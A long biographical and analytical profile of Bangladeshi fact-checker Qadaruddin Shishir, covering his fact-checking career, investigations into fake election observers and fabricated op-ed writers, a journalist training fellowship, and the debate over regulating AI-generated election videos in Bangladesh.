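# Qadaruddin Shishir: Bangladeshi fact-checker, former AFP editor and founder of The Dissent

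## His career, from television reporting to The Dissent

Qadaruddin Shishir is a Bangladeshi journalist who founded and edits The Dissent, an investigative news outlet in Bangladesh. He became known for fact-checking. In 2017 he and Zahed Arman started BD FactCheck, a small website that checked viral claims, which he ran as a volunteer. He later led the team at BOOM Bangladesh, which reviewed posts for Facebook, and then edited Bengali-language fact-checks at the Dhaka bureau of the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). He also trains reporters, and newspapers quote him on false content online, including AI-generated election videos.

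A fact-check is a published test of a specific claim, image or video against evidence that readers can inspect. Staff at organisations that specialise in fact-checking watch social media and the news for claims that are spreading, look for the origin of a photograph or quotation, and publish a verdict. They check claims that other people have already made public, whereas newspapers have long checked their own copy before printing it. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute in the United States, sets standards for the trade. For example, it expects at least 75% of an applicant's fact-checks to concern matters that could affect public welfare, and it rejects any applicant whose output is controlled by a state, party or politician.

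Fact-checking was almost unknown in Bangladesh in 2017. When Shishir was planning BD FactCheck early that year, he looked for others in the region who were already doing it and found Pratik Sinha and Mohammed Zubair, the founders of the Indian site Alt News. He described this in *Exposing disinformation is a crime in Modi's India*, an opinion piece in The Daily Star, after Delhi police arrested Zubair over a tweet in June 2022. He praised Alt News for countering disinformation and for exposing the people behind it. Exposing those people is closer to what The Dissent does today than to ordinary debunking.

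### BD FactCheck

Shishir and Arman set up the site in early 2017 as a trial, prompted by what Shishir called a "global hue and cry" over fake news around the 2016 US election. He was speaking to Fojo, a Swedish media institute, for its *Fact checking takes off in Bangladesh* (2020). This is the fullest published account of his early career, though Fojo had helped to train him through its own course.

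He had a day job for much of this time. Fojo, writing in July 2020, described him as a regular journalist at Jamuna Television in Dhaka in 2019, two years after the site began. BJIM's *Qadaruddin Shishir*, his profile at the network Bangladeshi Journalists in International Media, also lists regular contributions to The Daily Star and New Age in Dhaka and to the Indian sites Scroll.in and The Wire, all from before he took up fact-checking full time. The Daily Star's *Qadaruddin Shishir*, its author page for him, confirms that he wrote for the paper.

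By mid-2020 BD FactCheck had six people, some of them volunteers, with Shishir as editor-in-chief. They published on their website and on social media, mainly Facebook, the dominant platform in the country. They also encouraged newspapers and broadcasters to pick up their articles, which occasionally happened. They worked mostly on politics and health, and focused more on medical claims during the Covid-19 pandemic, because the health system was under strain and many people were treating themselves based on what they read online. In 2020 a BD FactCheck team won the Digital Khichuri Challenge, a start-up competition that Facebook and the United Nations Development Programme sponsored. The theme was Covid-19 stigma.

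Two student movements in 2018 produced a great deal of misinformation. One opposed the quotas that reserved government jobs for certain groups, and the other demanded safer roads after a bus killed two students in Dhaka. According to Fojo, BD FactCheck won a substantial following among students by countering this misinformation. Fojo also reported that newspapers were slowly checking their facts better because none of them wanted a public correction. It gave no count of errors or corrections, so this is best taken as an impression from people close to the site.

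In 2018, after their first year of practice, Shishir and his team took an extensive fact-checking course that Fojo ran with the Management and Resources Development Initiative (MRDI), a media development organisation in Dhaka. Shishir said the founders were "novices" when they started but that the team had since learned enough to train others. By 2024 MRDI was hiring him to teach.

BD FactCheck started in early 2017, which makes it one of the first fact-checking sites in Bangladesh, and it may have been the very first. Shishir wrote in The Daily Star that it was the first of its kind in the country, and BJIM calls it the first online portal in Bangladesh for debunking fake news. Minhaj Aman, who worked there as a fact-checker from April 2019 to May 2020, describes it the same way in his online CV. None of these sources is independent, since Shishir also co-founded BJIM and Aman was on the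 site's staff. Rumor Scanner, a later organisation, called itself the first initiative in Bangladesh to publish fact-checks through digital banners as well as websites, in papers filed with the IFCN. That claim is about format, so it can be true even if BD FactCheck was the first fact-checking site.

### BOOM Bangladesh and AFP

Shishir became a full-time fact-checker when he joined BOOM Bangladesh, the local arm of an Indian fact-checking company, in 2019 or the first half of 2020, after his time at Jamuna Television and before the Fojo article. BOOM Bangladesh belonged to the third-party fact-checking programme, in which Facebook's owner, now called Meta, pays outside organisations to review posts. Facebook can then label posts that reviewers find false and show them to fewer people. Aman, who also worked at BOOM Bangladesh, says it was the first organisation in the country to do this work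 for Meta.

Shishir kept BD FactCheck when he took the job. In July 2020 he was leading it as a volunteer and the BOOM team as an employee, and he joked that "we are competing mainly with ourselves". Fojo called the arrangement a paradox, but Shishir saw no conflict because, he said, the two had "different priorities and goals", citing BD FactCheck's media literacy teaching as an example. At the time he was preparing an online fact-checking course for young people.

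The answer is reasonable as far as it goes, since a volunteer site can spend its time on courses while a contractor has posts to review. But it doesn't address the harder question of whether someone leading a team that Facebook paid could be equally free to use his other site to criticise how Facebook handled falsehoods. There is no sign that the double role caused trouble in practice. Fojo did not report any rule for deciding whether the site or the team would take a given story.

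Shishir said BD FactCheck's core audience was young and mostly male, though many women also followed it. The hardest people to reach, he said, were older and religiously conservative. "They are used to believing in things without asking for facts or evidence." This was his impression as an editor, not a survey finding, but it suggests a limit on what a site like his could do in those years, since its following had grown out of student protests and the people it most wanted to persuade were outside that group.

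In the same interview, Shishir predicted more competition, partly because mainstream outlets might build their own fact-checking teams. He mentioned two newer initiatives that did not yet publish regularly. Independent fact-checking organisations did multiply. Global Voices' *How online disinformation fuels religious, ethnic and sociopolitical tensions* (2024) presented a Tech Global Institute analysis of the political upheaval of July and August 2024 that drew on data from six such organisations. Newsrooms were much slower to add fact-checkers, and MRDI's *Operational Report Digital Investigation Fellowship* (2025) counted only one news outlet in the country with a dedicated one.

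From BOOM he moved to AFP's Dhaka bureau as Bengali-language editor of the agency's fact-checking service. He joined after July 2020 and was in the post by April 2024. In 2021 he published a handbook of fact-checking and verification in Bengali. Like BOOM, AFP was one of Meta's accredited fact-checkers in Bangladesh. The bureau also did work beyond checking single posts, including an investigation, highlighted by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), into "fake experts" whose articles praised the government at the time.

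Sources disagree about when he left AFP. MRDI's yearly report on the project, *Promoting Fact Checking to Counter Misinformation in Bangladesh* (2025), lists him as the Bangladesh editor of AFP's fact-checking service at two training courses, in early April 2024 and from 28 to 30 May. By the launch of its Digital Investigation Fellowship on 12 December 2024, MRDI was describing him as AFP's former editor, but BSS, the state news agency, still gave him the AFP title on 10 March 2025.

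MRDI is the more reliable source here. Its account of the launch is a little weak by itself, since MRDI wrote it after the fellowship ended in April 2025 and could have applied a later description to an earlier event. The session plan is stronger evidence. It is headed "December 2024 – February 2025", but the last class took place on 8 April, so MRDI probably wrote the plan before the classes overran. The plan already lists Shishir as "Former Bangladesh Editor, AFP Factcheck". MRDI also dealt with him in person throughout the winter, and he taught a class in its office on 9 March, the day before the BSS report. Most likely, he left AFP between June and December 2024 and BSS used an old title.

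Eyamin Sajid, previously a senior correspondent at The Business Standard, is now the fact-check editor at AFP's Dhaka bureau, according to Mongabay's *Eyamin Sajid* and BJIM's *Md Eyamin*. Neither profile is dated, so they do not help establish which month Shishir left AFP.

### The Dissent

Shishir next founded The Dissent, which BJIM describes as an investigative news outlet based in Bangladesh. The Business Standard, a Dhaka daily, named him as its editor in late 2025. The launch date is uncertain. When the MRDI fellowship ended in April 2025, he was still described only as a former AFP editor, which suggests that The Dissent either did not yet exist or was not yet public. By mid-December, other newsrooms were reporting on its work.

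Sharif Osman Hadi, the spokesperson of the political group Inquilab Mancha and a prospective candidate for parliament, was shot in Dhaka on 12 December 2025. Police released a photograph of a suspect and asked the public for help. The Dissent then published the name of a former local leader of the Chhatra League, the banned student wing of the Awami League. UNB's *What we know about at least one of Hadi's would-be assassins* (2025) described how The Dissent's reporters had identified him. They compared security-camera footage of the attack with footage from a cultural centre where a man had sat near Hadi three days earlier, and with more than 50 pictures from Facebook and Instagram accounts in the suspect's name. Two face-matching applications matched the man at the cultural centre with those pictures. The gunman's wristwatch also looked like one the suspect wore in several of his photographs.

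This is digital investigation, the tracing of people and content through searches, archives, maps and metadata. It carries more risk than a fact-check. A fact-checker can usually show that a photograph is old by producing the original, but a likeness, a software match and a watch only give good reason to look at someone. They do not prove who fired, and a mistake would have put an innocent man in danger. Zulkarnain Saer, an Al Jazeera journalist, gave the same name as The Dissent had in a Facebook post, and UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, found an account in a similar name whose profile picture closely resembled the man in the police photograph.

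Shishir also co-founded BJIM, a group of Bangladeshi journalists who work for international media, as he did at AFP. BJIM calls him the pioneer of fact-check journalism in Bangladesh. That description has some basis in his early start, but it comes from a group he helped create. In August 2026, Al Jazeera released a film about him, *Bangladesh Truth Seeker*.

### Dismislab

There is no record that Shishir ever held a post at Dismislab, a fact-checking and media research unit in Dhaka. Press reports sometimes print his comments beside Dismislab's figures, so a reader could easily mistake him for its editor.

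Digitally Right Limited, a private company that does research and training on media and technology, owns Dismislab and funds it from its own research and business revenue, according to Dismislab's *Transparency* page. Its two founding directors are Badruddoza Babu, the chairman, and Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, the managing director. The company manages Dismislab's money and operations but says it stays out of editorial decisions.

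In August 2026, Dismislab's *Who We Are* listed nine people. Shishir was not among them, and nobody had the title of editor. An older, undated version lists six people, with Minhaj Aman as research lead, and does not include Shishir either. It is probably from about 2024 or earlier, because the web developer is listed with four years' experience there and more than six in the 2026 version.

The two staff lists don't rule out a short spell at Dismislab between them, but his known jobs leave little time for one. He was at AFP until sometime in the second half of 2024 and at The Dissent by late 2025. In between, MRDI introduced him only as a former AFP editor. BJIM's profile, which lists his fact-checking employers, does not mention Dismislab either.

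Shishir knows people at Digitally Right, or has at least worked alongside them. Aman worked at BD FactCheck while Shishir led it, and both also worked at BOOM Bangladesh. Most of the other connections are through MRDI. Babu was MRDI's head of capacity building as well as Digitally Right's chairman. In his MRDI role, he introduced the May 2024 course at which Shishir taught and, on 21 December, the first class of the fellowship. Chowdhury had once been MRDI's head of programme and communications, as GIJN noted when he became editor of its Bengali edition. By September 2024 Aman was research coordinator at Digitally Right. That month he taught a fact-checking session to about 48 students at Daffodil International University, under the same MRDI project that had employed Shishir in the spring.

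## His reporting and the journalists he has trained

The Daily Star's author page lists ten pieces by Shishir, from September 2019 to February 2024. The earliest are about free speech and rumour. From 2022 he wrote mostly about false stories and the people who spread them, and he twice criticised the mainstream press. In December 2022, for example, he pointed out that fact-checkers had debunked at least ten false or misleading stories in leading Bangladeshi newspapers and television channels, eight of them about the football World Cup. Most of the ten pieces are opinion, but two from early 2024 test specific claims and best show how he works.

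### The "independent" election observers

Bangladesh held a general election on 7 January 2024. The main opposition parties, including the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), boycotted it, and the United Nations, the European Union and Western governments declined to send full observer missions. Some people from Western countries came as individuals and called the vote fair. Bangladeshi media mostly presented them as independent, and some pro-government outlets made them sound like official observers for their countries. Canada's High Commission in Dhaka had to state publicly that Canada had sent no observers.

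Shishir looked into who these people were in *Observing the ‘election observers’*, which The Daily Star published three days after the vote. He tested the claim that they were independent observers. He mainly quoted the UN and foreign governments on whether the election itself was fair.

Shishir began with a definition from the European Platform for Democratic Elections, an EU-funded project, which describes fake observation as political activity that imitates credible monitoring to help particular politicians. An international declaration of principles requires non-partisan observers to have a credible and transparent method. Shishir also treated it as a warning sign when observers took money or lodging from a party to the election or made partisan remarks to the press.

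He then compared the visitors' conduct with these standards. A group of nine, led by the head of an Oklahoma lobbying firm, had told reporters in a press release that the vote was fair, without explaining how they had monitored it. According to media reports, the government had paid for the accommodation of observers it invited. Paulo Casaca, the founder of the South Asia Democratic Forum, had at least twice implied to journalists that the opposition was responsible for an arson attack on a train two days before the vote.

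Finally, he looked up each observer's past online. Shaoquett Moselmane, an Australian politician, had moved a motion in the New South Wales parliament in 2022 to celebrate the 76th birthday of Sheikh Hasina, Bangladesh's prime minister. Jim Bates, a former US congressman, had talked to Bangladesh's ambassador in Washington about lobbying American legislators for the country. Another observer was the political editor of EU Reporter, a Brussels website whose since-deleted marketing video invited governments and parties to sponsor favourable coverage.

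Shishir searched for 11 people and found that none represented a recognised election observation body. Two were staff or owners of lobbying and consulting firms, and he found no trace of another two or their credentials. He does not say clearly whether those four are among the 11, but they almost certainly are, because he discusses seven others by name.

The evidence against individuals is uneven. A parliamentary motion in honour of the prime minister is on the public record and bears directly on impartiality. A German consultant's attendance at a conference run by a group linked to the hiring of fake observers in 2018 is much weaker evidence. Shishir also brought up one observer's old personal scandals, which have nothing to do with independence, and he did not report asking any of the observers for a reply. That omission is normal in opinion pages, where The Daily Star ran the piece, but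 it would be a real gap in a formal fact-check. These weaknesses do not affect the main finding, which depends only on which organisations the observers came from.

### The "India Out" fact-check

In an article on 1 February 2024, Shishir challenged Indian news reports that the BNP had launched the "India Out" campaign. The campaign urged Bangladeshis to stop buying Indian goods, out of anger at India's support for Hasina's government. Shishir illustrated the article with a screenshot from Firstpost, an Indian outlet, with a caption describing its video as making the claim "without evidence".

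He traced the claim to Weekly Blitz, a Bangladeshi publication, on 11 January, and then to The Eurasian Times on 15 January, according to OZ Arab Media's *Controversy centering BNP and ‘India Out’ movement*, a hostile reply to his article. More than ten Indian outlets made the same claim, a count that Parvez (2024), in *India’s role in Bangladesh elections sparks outrage*, credited to "an AFP fact checker", evidently Shishir. Parvez explained that many BNP leaders and activists had embraced the boycott, but the party had not officially endorsed it.

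The campaign's best-known promoter, the exiled activist Pinaki Bhattacharya, announced it in mid-January, according to the German broadcaster DW. The first article blaming the BNP therefore seems to have come out slightly before his announcement, although calls for a boycott may already have been circulating online. The hostile reply's author argued that the BNP had made the campaign a success, but even he conceded that social media influencers opposed to the ruling Awami League had started it.

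The BNP's position later shifted. Himal Southasian reported that in late March a senior leader, Ruhul Kabir Rizvi, threw down his Indian-made shawl in solidarity with the boycott. This doesn't contradict Shishir's February verdict, which was about who launched the campaign, because Rizvi joined one that already existed. But someone who read the fact-check in April could easily have concluded that the BNP had nothing to do with the boycott. That was no longer true, and it had never been quite true of the party's activists.

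### AFP's "fake experts"

In September 2023, four months before the election, AFP published an investigation into opinion articles that praised the Bangladeshi government. Shishir was probably on AFP's staff by then. The Daily Star gave his title as AFP's Bangladesh fact-check editor in January 2024. AFP credited no individual reporter in the text, and neither did GIJN when it chose the investigation as one of the best from Bangladesh that year, so there is no basis for crediting him with a particular part of it.

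For *Fake experts drive disinformation before Bangladesh polls*, AFP reporters analysed more than 700 articles from at least 60 news sites in Bangladesh and abroad. The articles carried 35 bylines, all of which first appeared online in 2022. The reporters found no visible social media profiles for these writers and no research papers by them in academic journals.

At least 17 of the 35 writers claimed links to major universities in the West and Asia, but AFP could find no record of them there. Eight universities confirmed that they had never heard of nine of the writers. The reporters also found that eight writers used photographs of other people, including a fashion influencer from India. Some articles appeared in both English and Bengali under different names. One article quoted a real professor in the Netherlands, who told AFP that the quotations were "entirely fabricated".

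One of the most frequent bylines was Doreen Chowdhury, which appeared on at least 60 articles. Her photograph showed an Indian actor, and the University of Groningen, where she was supposedly a doctoral researcher, had no record of her. When AFP wrote to the email address under her articles, someone replied that the name was an alias used for security reasons but would not give a real identity or explain the photograph.

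AFP said it could not prove whether the 35 people existed. Many real academics have no social media profile, so the lack of one proves little. The borrowed photographs and the universities' denials are much stronger evidence because they show that particular credentials were false, but they don't show who wrote the articles or who paid for them.

The government came under suspicion because the articles surged around September 2022, when the foreign ministry was looking for "good columnists" to counter what it called propaganda. BenarNews noted in *Exposé about op-eds by dubious writers shocks Bangladeshi journalists* that AFP mentioned this but did not claim a link. The foreign minister, A.K. Abdul Momen, told AFP he had no time to comment, but later told BenarNews that his government had never hired anyone to write in its favour and that "there is no writer panel for us".

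Muhammad Faruk Khan, the Awami League lawmaker who chaired the relevant parliamentary committee, also denied any government connection. But he said the committee had "not yet" sent the ministry the recommendations it wanted about columnists, so the ministry seems to have looked for writers. This doesn't contradict Momen's denial that it hired any, but it makes his denial less reassuring.

Several editors admitted they had not checked. Mubin S Khan, feature editor of The Business Standard, told AFP "we trusted the credentials". Nurul Kabir, the editor of New Age, had stopped running such pieces because he suspected vested interests were pushing them, but he was still shocked to learn that the writers might be fictitious. Zafar Sobhan of the Dhaka Tribune said his paper was confirming the names and removing the articles. BenarNews had also received similar submissions. Nobody answered when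 its editors wrote back with questions, and it never published any of them.

### The Dissent and the Hadi shooting

The Dissent's best-documented investigation identified a suspect in the December 2025 shooting of Sharif Osman Hadi. UNB's *Osman Hadi's suspected shooter* (2025) described the suspect as an activist from Dhaka's Adabor area. The Dissent was still little known, and DigiBangla Tech's *DMP Seeks Public Help to Trace Suspect in Shooting* called it "The Dissident".

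The identification took two steps, the second weaker than the first. Face-matching software linked a man who had sat near Hadi at a cultural centre to Facebook and Instagram accounts. The reporters then had to link that man to the gunman. According to DW, the attackers wore masks, so the reporters could have seen little of the gunman's face and would have had to rely largely on a similar-looking wristwatch and his general appearance. Sitting near Hadi was not suspicious in itself. DigiBangla Tech cited reports that the suspect had taken part in Hadi's election campaign, which would also explain why he was there.

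Prothom Alo's *Osman Hadi shooting* reported that police released a photograph of the same man the day after the shooting and said they had identified him from security-camera footage. This supports The Dissent's result, but both identifications used camera footage of the attack, so they could contain the same mistake. DigiBangla Tech noted at the time that police had not officially confirmed the media's claims about him.

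Hadi died in a Singapore hospital the following week. By then police said they had identified the gunman and the motorcycle driver and believed the two had crossed illegally into India. The man The Dissent identified became the prime accused. In a video message, he denied any part in the killing and claimed to be in Dubai. India Blooms reported his denial in *Osman Hadi killing* but had not verified the video.

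### The Digital Investigation Fellowship

By the winter of 2024, Shishir had written a Bengali handbook, which BJIM lists as *Fact Checking and Verification Handbook*, and taught short courses for MRDI. That winter he designed and taught a longer programme, a fellowship for six early-career journalists, which MRDI ran with the Swiss embassy in Dhaka. MRDI reasoned that debunking individual false posts treats only the symptoms, so it wanted reporters who could trace a falsehood to the people behind it.

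Four of the six fellows came from the newspapers Kalbela and The Business Standard, the broadcaster Channel 24 and the state news agency BSS. Another was a researcher and programme assistant at GTV, a television channel, and the sixth was a master's student in journalism. According to MRDI's *Digital Investigation Fellowship*, they met for twelve three-hour sessions between 21 December 2024 and 8 April 2025. From the third session, Shishir generally planned one hour of explanation and two of practice.

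Shishir first taught the fellows to distinguish misinformation, which is false or misleading whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive, from disinformation, which people spread in order to deceive. The fellows then studied the history and ethics of fact-checking and practised on real posts. Next, he introduced digital investigation through the story of Bellingcat, a group known for investigating with publicly available online material. He also gave a whole session to media, politics and the economy, including who owns the press in Bangladesh and India. Such a session is unusual in a course on verification tools, but it suits a country where AFP had found newspapers publishing opinion articles under the names of invented academics.

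In February the work became more technical. The fellows examined reported cases of communal violence and learned to check websites, user-posted material and possible bots. They mapped the people and accounts in disinformation networks and practised recovering deleted pages from web archives. A session on maps covered satellite images, street-level photographs and SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's position at a given place and time. Reporters can use it to check whether the shadows in a photograph match the time it was supposedly taken.

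In March the fellows moved on to pictures and video. In the image class they ran reverse image searches on photographs from political pages, and the plan also covered AI-made images. The video class, on 15 March, covered deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered videos, images or audio that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The fellows practised spotting signs of a deepfake, examined metadata (the details stored in a file, such as when a device recorded it) and used tools to go through footage frame by frame. At normal speed a viewer can miss a face that flickers at the edges or a hand that briefly changes shape. Such a fault is good evidence of a fake, but a video without one may still be fake, especially as the software that makes deepfakes improves. The fellows still had to find out where a clip first appeared and who had posted it, which they had spent February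 learning to do.

The last two classes were on archiving evidence and writing up a fact-check. For the archiving class, Shishir planned to invite a team that had preserved material from the uprising of July and August 2024, to show how they had worked.

Each fellow also produced an investigation. MRDI says these covered attacks on minorities, communal violence and political affairs. The fellows developed their ideas in class and submitted the stories by 20 April, and Shishir finalised them. In the clearest result MRDI reports, Tanzila Akhter of Channel 24 said her newsroom had assigned her to a new fact-checking section in recognition of the fellowship. This matters because few newsrooms in Bangladesh have their own fact-checker.

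This is still one person's account, in a report by the organisation that ran the course. Channel 24 may have planned its section anyway and picked the colleague with the right training. The six had also won places on a competitive-sounding programme about digital investigation, so they were probably keener on the subject than most reporters, and there was no comparable group of untrained reporters to measure them against. Shishir both taught them and edited their final stories, so the stories are weak evidence of what they could do without him. Because the reporting period ended on 20 April, MRDI could not say whether any of them was still doing this work a year later. Shishir himself said that Bangladesh lacked full-time journalists working on disinformation and that the fellowship would fill the gap "to some extent".

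In March 2025, while the fellowship was still running, he also taught a workshop for the Centre for Governance Studies in Dhaka. Journalists from 20 national outlets attended, according to BSS's *CGS hosts fact-checking workshop for Journalists* (2025), and the workshop covered digital verification, false content on social media and ways to investigate it. The centre was holding similar workshops in all eight of Bangladesh's administrative divisions. BSS did not report what the participants later did with the training.

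## His views on AI-made election videos

Shishir's published views on AI in politics come from short comments he gave two newspapers before the election of 12 February 2026, the first since the 2024 uprising removed Sheikh Hasina. In mid-2025 he told the Dhaka Tribune which AI campaign videos the law should allow. Late that year he told The Business Standard where political disinformation came from and who could regulate it.

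He made the first of these comments as AI-generated videos styled as street interviews were spreading on Facebook, where they had begun to appear in June 2025. In one, an AI-generated woman who appears to be Hindu says she will vote for Jamaat-e-Islami, the country's largest Islamist party. In another, a tired old rickshaw puller, also AI-generated, promises it his vote. Toma (2025) reported for Dismislab, in *GenAI Storms Bangladesh’s Pre-Election Campaigns*, that supporters had made most of the clips with Veo, Google's video generator, whose third version came out that May. Jamaat's supporters seem to have started the trend, and supporters of the BNP, the Awami League and the new student-led National Citizen Party (NCP) soon copied it.

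These are synthetic voter videos, AI-made clips in which an invented citizen endorses or attacks a party.

### Allow the positive, ban the negative

Shishir wanted the government or the Election Commission to regulate AI-made campaign videos by law before the vote, according to Dhaka Tribune's *AI-generated videos stir political storm ahead of Bangladesh elections*. Parties could use AI for positive campaign videos that carried "a specific disclaimer", but the law would ban "negative or rivalry campaigns or hate speech videos". The newspaper printed only a sentence or two of his proposal, so he may have had exceptions in mind. No later statement by him on the subject has come to light in English or Bengali.

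The rickshaw puller video is a hard case for Shishir's rule because its positive message would make it legal with a disclaimer, yet it would still present support from a man who does not exist. Tropa Majumdar, an academic who directs an advertising agency, told Toma that such videos are unethical because "the entire premise is a lie", though she conceded that they are harder to stop once the maker discloses the use of AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI organisation Humane Intelligence, thought they could be more dangerous than familiar deepfakes "because we're often less on guard". Shishir's rule would still have prohibited all 70 videos in Toma's sample, since none carried an AI label.

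Favourable deepfakes raise the same problem. AI-made pictures falsely showed Tarique Rahman, the BNP leader who became prime minister after the election, digging in a field with a spade and shaking hands with children at events he never attended, according to Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026). Dismislab likewise sorted the campaign's false claims into flattery and attack in *The Election, as told through praise and smear* (Raso, 2026).

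One satirical clip on a page that supported the Awami League called the NCP the "National Cheaters' Party" and recommended it to anyone who wanted to learn deception. With a clear AI label, hardly anyone would mistake this for a real interview, and newspaper cartoonists have always mocked parties in much the same way. Shishir's rule, as printed, would still ban the clip, as well as an AI presenter who accurately read out a rival's broken promises.

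Officials would also struggle to tell which videos are positive. Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act* described clips of women in bikinis who say they will vote for an Islamist party. The women endorse the party, but the clips are obviously meant to embarrass it.

The rule works best on false accusations. In January 2026, a Facebook page called Uttorbongo Television posted a video of a woman with one arm who claimed that BNP leaders had taken her money for a disability card and then threatened her. *They look like voters. They're AI* (Rabbi, 2026) reported that Shishir's own outlet, The Dissent, had checked the clip and concluded that it was made with AI, apparently from a picture of Rikta, a garment worker who survived the 2013 Rana Plaza factory collapse. A disclaimer would do little to help Rikta or the people accused in the video.

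Some evidence suggests that attacks deserve stricter treatment. The Daily Star collected 220 disinformation posts between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026 and classed 155 as defamatory, according to its analysis, republished in Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026). Md Abdul Alim, an election expert, told Prothom Alo that an AI video humiliating a candidate could provoke supporters to violence. But most of this evidence concerns false attacks, and Shishir's wording also covers true ones.

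### Labels and free speech

Fahmidul Huq, a media scholar at Bard College in the United States who used to teach at Dhaka University, made a simpler proposal in the same Dhaka Tribune article. He wanted the Election Commission to require a label on all AI-made promotional content, and he wanted parties to make public commitments about their use of AI. He also told Toma that Bangladesh needed forensic laboratories to detect synthetic media.

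Huq's proposal spares officials from judging whether a video is positive. It would allow the labelled satire and require the makers of the rickshaw puller video to disclose that they used AI. But it would also allow a labelled video in which an invented witness accuses a party of murder, so it needs a separate law against false accusations. Both men's proposals depend on someone detecting unlabelled AI videos. Huq's is closer to common practice abroad. By mid-2025, 23 American states required disclosure of AI in election material, while Texas and Minnesota banned political deepfakes for a set period before a vote. For state elections in Bihar, India's election commission required AI labels covering at least 10% of the picture, according to Islam and Abrar in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*.

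The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried the general objection that criminalising disinformation could inadvertently criminalise free speech, though nobody appears to have published a free-speech objection to Shishir's rule in particular. This is a practical worry in Bangladesh. The European Union's election observation mission warned that the country's Cyber Security Ordinance defines prohibited speech so vaguely that officials can apply it arbitrarily. It also noted that in December 2025 a student leader filed a defamation case over Facebook posts against 18 defendants, including a satirical platform. A ban on "negative" videos would give politicians another way to bring such cases. Shishir knows this danger because he has written about Mohammed Zubair's arrest in India.

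### The 10 percent figure

Shishir also told the Dhaka Tribune that digital literacy in Bangladesh was "around 10 percent". He gave no source, and no survey with that result has turned up. The nearest official figure is the share of individuals with access to a computer, which the government's statistics bureau put at 9% in 2024–25, according to The Business Standard's *Nearly one in 10 homes in Bangladesh owns a computer*. He may have had this figure in mind, but people can watch Facebook videos without a computer, and access to one doesn't teach them to spot fakes.

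*Digital Literacy and Access to Public Services*, a study begun in 2019 by the BRAC Institute of Governance and Development in Dhaka, came closer to measuring literacy itself. It surveyed rural people across the country on their access to technology and their digital skills. The EU EOM cited the institute's finding that 82% of the rural population had low or no digital skills. This supports Shishir's general concern, but 10% looks too low on this definition, because 18% of rural people had better skills and towns probably do better still. The survey also predates realistic AI video.

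### How much AI content there was

Toma counted the AI campaign videos that appeared on her own public Facebook feeds from 18 to 28 June 2025. After she removed repeats, 70 remained, with more than 23 million views and about a million reactions in total. This is good evidence that the videos reached a large audience early on. Her count isn't a national total, because Facebook chooses what each user sees and one researcher's feed misses most of what circulates.

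Islam and Abrar, working for Dismislab, picked 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI videos. They collected everything uploaded from 1 to 15 January 2026 by these pages and profiles and by linked YouTube and TikTok accounts. They found more than 800 AI videos, some posted on several platforms and not all about the election.

| Platform | AI videos reviewed | Share without an AI label |
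|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 576 | 60% |
| YouTube | 181 | 94% |
| TikTok | 50 | 100% |

The percentages describe pages that habitually post AI videos and may not hold for others. They also understate the problem on Facebook, where the label appeared only in the main app, not on a computer or in Facebook Lite, a slimmed-down version of the app. This matters for both Shishir's rule and Huq's, because a disclaimer inside the video would appear wherever the video was watched, while a platform's label might not.

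Dismislab's review of 2025, *The rise of AI, familiar faces in disinformation headlines, and unfamiliar actors* (Raso, 2026), gathered 5,706 reports from nine fact-checking organisations, including The Dissent, and merged those about the same falsehood. Of the resulting 4,131 distinct false claims, 417, or about one in ten, involved AI-made content. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so this share is only a rough guide to what people saw. It may well undercount clips of synthetic voters, because an invented man saying how he will vote makes no ordinary factual claim to debunk.

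A larger share of the posts The Daily Star collected around the turn of the year used AI (58 of 220), but most still did not. The paper drew the posts from a watchlist of 615 pages and profiles known for disinformation and hate speech, so this sample is no more representative. In *Night of rumours*, Rahman writes that old or manipulated videos and fake "photocards", graphics that imitate a news outlet's quotation cards, were still common on the eve of the vote. A law covering only AI videos, as Shishir proposed, would not have applied to most of the documented falsehoods.

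None of these counts shows that the videos changed votes. The EU EOM identified 173 AI-generated videos with 23 million views, by coincidence the same total as Toma's. More than half promoted Jamaat and a fifth promoted the BNP. Across the wider online campaign, Jamaat and its ally the NCP drew about ten times as many views as the BNP. Yet the BNP won 209 seats in a landslide, even though it had been the target in 47 of the 72 AI cases that Global Voices reviewed. Views did not predict the winner, though the BNP might have won by more without the videos.

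Some viewers were clearly fooled. Uttorbongo Television's most popular clip, in which an invented fruit seller criticises the BNP, passed eight million views, and people praised his wisdom in the comments, according to Jago News' *Humans who never lived now shape public opinion in Bangladesh’s politics*. But commenters are a small and unrepresentative part of an audience, and some may be fake accounts. In January, Prothom Alo reported that nobody had studied what share of viewers believed such videos.

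### What the Election Commission did

The Election Commission finalised a code of conduct in September 2025, after the first wave of videos, and published it in the official gazette in November. UNB's *EC to fight misuse of AI* gives the main provisions. Clause 16 forbids the use of AI for malicious purposes in any election matter. It also forbids false, misleading, hateful or defamatory content meant to mislead voters or damage someone's reputation, whether or not AI produced it. Offenders faced up to six months in prison, a fine of 150,000 taka, or both. Prothom Alo's *No posters allowed in parliamentary election campaigning* reported that the Commission could also cancel a candidacy. A new article in the election law, 73A, made spreading such content a corrupt practice.

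The Commission's rules only partly overlap with Shishir's proposal. They banned hateful and defamatory videos but not negative campaigning in itself. The Commission's spokesman, Md. Ruhul Amin Mollick, told Islam and Abrar that "dishonest intent" mainly meant spreading false information and that criticism was acceptable if it was not false. This approach handles satire and fair criticism better than Shishir's. But the Commission did not require the disclaimer that both Shishir and Huq had wanted. Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, told Islam and Abrar that the law was unclear and that the Commission should have explicitly ordered disclaimers.

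It was also unclear who had to obey the code. Islam and Abrar quote it as binding parties, candidates and anyone acting on a candidate's behalf, but UNB's summary also includes supporters. The difference matters because the people behind one of the main pages told Toma that activists had launched the campaign on their own, and a Jamaat official also denied organising it.

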